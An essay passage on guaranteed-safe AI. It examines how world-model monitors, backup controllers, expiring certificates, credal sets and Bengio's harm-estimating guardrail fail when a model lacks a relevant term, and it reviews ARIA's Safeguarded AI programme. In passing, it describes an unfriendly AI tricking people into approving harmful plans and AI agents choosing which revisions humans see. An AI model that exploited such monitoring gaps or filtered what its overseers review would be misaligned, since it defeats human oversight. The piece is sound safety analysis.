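Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, rejects any goal that points to things inside an AI's model. It argues that "ontologies break and reshape as the AI learns and changes", so such a goal may not carry over when the AI improves itself. It wants a goal that consists entirely of formal mathematics, with no human concepts for the AI to interpret. Given this goal, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should choose good actions. Researchers would then have to design an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough. Orthogonal wants the goal to be right from a certain point onwards, whereas it expects goals tied to a model to eventually stop being right.

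The goal "find the largest prime factor of this number" clearly meets the first condition, because it means the same under any physics, but it doesn't protect anybody. For a goal to concern people, its mathematics must define them or pick them out from a mathematical description of the universe. Orthogonal's plan also requires the AI to pursue its goal in the worlds we probably live in, so something has to connect the formulas to those worlds.

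People would therefore have to do the translation once, before switching the AI on, into a language that never changes. Errors would be very serious, because Orthogonal believes that the AI has to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world. If the definition of a person left somebody out, nobody could correct it.

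## Detecting a wrong model and withdrawing the guarantee

Guaranteed-safe AI does not need a definition of a person as permanent as Orthogonal's. A lift's safety certificate doesn't have to hold for every lift that anyone will ever build, because it expires and an inspector can cancel it sooner. Similarly, a safety specification need not remain valid under the next world model if people notice that the present model is wrong and withdraw the guarantee before anybody gets hurt. This is the strongest reply to the worry about revision, and there is a procedure for doing it.

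### Monitoring, backup and expiry

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, the deployment software can disable the main controller. Disabling it could be dangerous on its own, for example in a moving car, so a trusted backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Developers can also deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they have verified it again by then.

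The backup controller has to take over early enough to keep the system safe. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals favours backups that can do this from anywhere the main controller could take the system within a short time. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake, and the monitor checks it every half-second. The robot could travel half a metre before the next check and another half-metre while braking, so the backup has to take over whenever a stationary obstacle is less than a metre ahead. The main controller can then be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof relies on the monitor and the backup.

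But the backup's proof also holds only relative to a world model. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the backup has fewer rules to follow, and its model relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Weaker assumptions hold in more situations, but they don't add terms that the model lacks. A backup that stops the warehouse robot's wheels protects somebody standing in the aisle, but not somebody the robot has already pinned against a shelf. If neither model has a term for being pinned, the backup will hold the person there without violating its specification.

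A certificate with a fixed period expires even if no alarm goes off. Someone then has to decide whether to renew it, and by that time biologists may have discovered a new route to a toxin, or the warehouse may have bought forklifts. A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the proof covers fewer steps. But the risk still adds up across renewals. If the robot runs for a hundred ten-step periods, the model's limit of 0.001 per step allows up to a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that somebody enters its cell at some point. And if renewal means only rerunning the verifier on the old model, the check will succeed every time, whatever people have learned since.

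In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple prefers a shutdown timer to a shutdown button. A timer lets people change course periodically, provided the specification is good enough to keep most of them "physically and mentally intact" until the timer runs out. The right length for the timer depends on how quickly the model might go out of date. For the highest-level policy in his 2022 draft, he imagined a limit of "some number of decades", long enough that biologists could revise their idea of a toxin several times.

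### What a monitor can check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) is a method for deriving monitors from a verified model. One monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from the previous sensor readings to the current ones. As long as some run could, the real run matches a run of the model, and the safety proof applies to it. A second monitor checks the controller's commands before the machine carries them out. ModelPlex derives the monitoring conditions by formal proof, so nobody has to trust that a programmer copied the model correctly.

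A switch to a backup can still fail in practice. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested one in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, by flying a simulated drone for about 1,500 kilometres. Backup controllers averted a possible failure more than 100 times, but the drone still crashed over 30 times because the computer didn't run the backup program soon enough after the monitor triggered the switch. The guarantee depended on programs running on schedule, which the ordinary operating system did not ensure.

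Monitors work best when a model rules something out completely. If the warehouse model allows people to move at most one cell per step, one person moving two cells in a step proves it wrong. Probabilities are much harder to check. Suppose the true chance of somebody entering the robot's cell is 0.002 per step instead of 0.001. Over 10,000 steps, that would mean about 20 entries on average instead of 10. An alarm that goes off at 16 entries would detect the change 84% of the time, and would go off by mistake about 5% of the time if the model were right. But by then people would have entered the robot's cell at least 16 times, which the specification was meant to prevent.

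Making a model safer to rely on can also make its errors harder to detect. Engineers who want a sound proof let the model allow for everything people might do, so a monitor can never observe human behaviour that contradicts it. This is acceptable if the list of possible behaviours is complete, but it leaves the monitor with little to check in the part of the world that engineers understand least.

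### When every prediction is right

Suppose the robot's wheels grind a fine dust from the floor, and breathing it for years damages workers' lungs. The world model covers positions, speeds and batteries, and predicts all of them correctly, so no alarm goes off and the verifier renews each certificate while the workers become ill.

The model isn't inaccurate by Dalrymple and colleagues' standard, which only requires the model to include effects that are relevant to the specification. This specification doesn't mention lungs. A monitor compares the model with the world, but the mistake here is in what people chose to model.

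A monitor also inherits mistakes from the software that turns sensor readings into states. If that software treats a forklift's rider as part of the forklift, it reports that nobody is in the robot's cell. If the model also predicted an empty cell, the monitor finds no mismatch. In the Tempe crash, a monitor could have detected that the car kept predicting a moving woman was standing still. A monitor for seL4's confidentiality model would have missed leaks through timing, because it would have had no clock.

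Engineers could install a dust sensor, but probably only if they already suspected dust. A better safeguard would be to collect information that doesn't pass through the model, such as sick leave, complaints and insurance claims. Doctors and workers write these records in their own words, so the records can reveal a harm for which the model has no term. They are slow, though, and if the damage takes ten years to appear, the robot will have passed ten annual renewals by then.

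### What the error bound covers

Run-time monitoring looks for errors after deployment, while Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ allows for them in advance. With an error chance ε of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the bound is

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905

With a thousand steps, the bound was only 37%, so it gives a good reason to keep deployments short.

An error in the vocabulary doesn't fit this formula. If only false predictions count as errors, ε stays at zero and the bound stays at 1 despite the dust. The bound is then correct, because the robot meets its specification, but meeting it doesn't protect the workers' lungs.

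Suppose engineers instead count a missing term as an error, and think there is a 10% chance that the model lacks one that matters. That chance is the same whether the robot runs for one step or a thousand, because the term is either missing from the start or it isn't. A shorter deployment helps only if somebody looks for the missing term before the next deployment. The 10% is also a guess, because engineers can estimate ordinary errors by comparing predictions with readings, but have no similar way to count terms that nobody has thought of.

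### Credal sets and unknown states

Credal sets also allow for a wrong model. Davidad compares them to calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. An engineer who can't justify one figure for how often people cross the aisle can include every distribution from one to twenty crossings an hour. The verifier checks the worst of these distributions rather than an average, which could hide a bad possibility.

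However, all the distributions in a credal set cover the same list of states. The widest possible set contains every distribution over that list, so it allows for any mistake about how often those states occur, but it gives no probability to a state that isn't listed. For example, if the listed states are heads and tails, the set can let the chance of heads be anything from 0 to 1 and still give no probability to the coin rolling down a drain.

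Engineers could add a state called "something else" to a model. ARIA's call allows for a similar idea. It lists probability, nondeterminism and partiality as kinds of uncertainty that models should be able to combine. Partiality means that a model may give no prediction. ARIA also welcomes work on sets of *subprobability measures*, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. A model could use one to assign 0.95 to the outcomes it describes and leave the other 0.05 unassigned.

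This would be an honest way to admit that a model is incomplete. But nobody can tell how much of the open 0.05 is harmful, so a cautious verifier has to count all of it as a violation. For the warehouse robot, the proved bound is 0.00996 and the limit is 0.01, which leaves only about 0.00004, over ten steps, for everything nobody has thought of. Engineers would have to justify that number without knowing what it covers.

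A commenter on davidad's draft summarises the hope behind the approach. People build a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". If an unfriendly AI tries to trick them into accepting a harmful plan, at least one model in the set should predict the harm in its high-level terms. The lower levels would help with the dust, since a chemical model can describe particles in a lung. But someone would still have to connect those particles to a high-level term such as "injury" before the verifier could count them as harm.

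### Averaging the probability of harm

Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since proposed a system that considers many theories at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain the world without having goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The system could act as a guardrail for a less trustworthy AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if it is too high. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea.

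The estimate is a weighted average:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

The first factor is how strongly the data support a theory, and the second is how likely harm would be if that theory were true. Here is an invented example for one order in the DNA screening system:

| Theory about the sequence | Weight | Chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing in living cells | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
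| It is slightly toxic | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Cells turn it into a strong toxin | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0332 |

If the limit is 0.01, the guardrail rejects the order, even though the risk is far below that under the theory with 70% of the weight. A team that relied only on that theory would have approved the order.

Such exact averages are usually impractical to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the weights more accurately with more computation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues also studied a more cautious rule that uses the worst case among the theories that remain plausible. The rule's guarantee holds only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

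Averaging makes revision smoother because a new theory gains weight gradually as the data come to support it, instead of replacing the old model all at once. But the second factor in the formula requires "harm" to have a meaning in every theory, including new ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ideas that could help. One is to favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss. "Harm" could then be a word in each theory's description, and an AI system would judge whether it applies. This approach is as flexible as a specification in ordinary language, but it is just as hard to prove anything about. The other idea is to define harm by how "a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome". This definition stays the same across theories, but each theory would have to include the humans and a way for them to learn what happened. If they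 saw only a video of the outcome, the guardrail would have the same weakness as the human simulator in the vault.

Suppose the toxin theory in the table has no term for harm. If the guardrail leaves that theory out of the sum, the total is 0.0032 and the order goes through. If it counts the theory's whole weight as harm, the total is 0.0532, more than five times the limit. The second choice is safer, for the same reason that a conservative translation is, but many new theories might arrive without the old terms. Scientific progress could then make the guardrail block harmless orders until people had worked out what "harm" means in each new theory.

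### Who revises the model in Safeguarded AI

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme gives much of this work to people. In an earlier version of its thesis, ARIA planned for experts in each domain to write world models and specifications with the help of AI "copilots". Human teams would audit the models, because the proofs depend on the models being right about what might happen. Groups of stakeholders would decide which risks were acceptable. In its 2024 call, ARIA added that these groups should be able to keep adjusting the specification as needs shift and "unforeseen complexities" appear.

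AI systems can help people find what they have left out. davidad's 2022 draft included AI services that search for possible futures that fit the formal model but would greatly surprise people, and for futures that satisfy everything people have asked for but that people would strongly disapprove of. The second search is a direct test for lost coverage. It would find the falling box in a model that includes shelves, but it would miss the dust until somebody added it to the model, because the services can build futures only from things the model can describe.

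ARIA's current thesis describes software for managing revisions. AI agents and people could work on separate branches of a model and merge them later. If two changes conflict, the software should identify the constraint they violate, whereas ordinary version control shows only which lines of text differ. The database could also require a proof before it accepts a change. It would check changes incrementally, so adding a fact wouldn't mean rechecking everything.

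These tools would deal well with a loss of proof. They should also expose many losses of meaning, since a specification that refers to a deleted term would violate a constraint. This provides most of what davidad's "rebasing" of preferences requires, except the choice of a new meaning. The thesis relies on people to deal with a loss of coverage. It predicts that trust will concentrate in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and it calls for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

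Most of this is still a plan. The programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally set aside £18 million for a team that would train AI systems to write models and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple dropped this part because he expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of the same abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

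ARIA also made cybersecurity the main focus and cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, though existing projects could finish. It now accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

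The attacks could provide useful evidence about incomplete models, because an attacker isn't limited to the model's vocabulary. Someone who steals a key by measuring a computer's power consumption has found a gap in the model, even if the proof has no term for power. But the new focus means the programme will probably produce less evidence about words like "person" and "harm". The terms used to describe software are much more settled than those used to describe a hospital or a warehouse, so success with software wouldn't show that the same tools can carry a specification about people from one model to the next.

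### Revision by people and by agents

De Blanc's agent cannot consult anyone when it translates its goal, and its programmers may never learn that it has done so. In guaranteed-safe AI, people can revise the model between deployments and look up why somebody wrote the old specification. While the robot is stopped, they can debate at length what "in the robot's cell" means without causing harm.

People also have reasons to avoid a revision. If a hospital depends on an AI system to schedule operations, withdrawing the system's certificate means cancelling operations, so managers may prefer to treat the evidence against the model as noise. An agent that wants accurate predictions has no such motive to keep an old model, though it may have worse motives when it translates its goal into the new model's terms. A fixed expiry date helps because somebody has to renew the certificate to keep the system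 running. But if renewal is routine, the people responsible may approve it without reading the model.

The contrast is also weaker in some designs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, one advantage of using neural networks to estimate how well theories fit the data is that the networks can continue training while the system runs. The weights of the theories would then change during deployment, with no pause for people to reconsider the specification. Developers could keep the vocabulary stable by fixing the list of theories and letting only the weights change. Adding a theory with new terms would then require a new deployment.

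AI agents may also write most of the revisions that people approve. ARIA wants a small human team to steer and audit a much larger group of agents, and plans interfaces that direct people's attention to the decisions they need to make. This could work well if the software can recognise those decisions, but a change that moves a forklift's rider from "person" to "vehicle" may look like a minor correction among thousands of others. If the agents choose what to show people, they in effect take over part of the translation. The programme could reduce this risk by requiring human approval for every change to a term that appears in a specification.

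### Is the world too complex to model?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guaranteed-safe AI promises too much. A proof concerns symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as a model describes that world. Researchers can't model people, living cells or societies in nearly enough detail for strong guarantees, and can't measure their current state precisely enough to start the calculation. He thought that at best we might get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He also stressed that somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical system to check that it still matched its description.

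In their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues gave three replies to the general objection. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. This handles chaotic weather or unpredictable customers well but deals poorly with terms the model lacks, since neither ε nor an ordinary credal set measures what the vocabulary leaves out.

Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably. An AI can only do that if the world is predictable enough, in which case a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a plan and a safety proof need different knowledge. A burglar has to predict the lock and the guard, while someone proving that the burglary will hurt nobody must also know whether the guard has a weak heart. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model, and accidents like the dust don't require an accurate plan.

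The third reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, so Dickson's objection would count against every alternative too, whereas a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. Regulators can ask, for example, why the model limits people to one cell per step. But nobody wrote down an assumption that there is no dust. The model just omits it, and a regulator who reads the model may overlook the omission as easily as the engineers did.

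Other methods also fail in different ways from proofs. A year-long trial in a real warehouse covers only the situations that arise, but the floor produces dust even if the testers have no word for it, and a medical check-up at the end might detect the first signs of illness. A proof covers every situation in the model but none of the harms outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a portfolio of methods and several layers of protection, and incomplete vocabularies are a strong reason to follow that advice.

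Dalrymple expects many failures of his approach to be harmless. If the world turns out to be too complex, the proved bounds will be too weak to justify deployment, and the AI's plan will never leave the secure computer. In a discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, he calls this "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly escaping control). He is right when the complexity is in the model and makes the proof fail. But leaving something out usually makes a proof easier, so a model without dust is more likely to produce a certificate than one that includes it.
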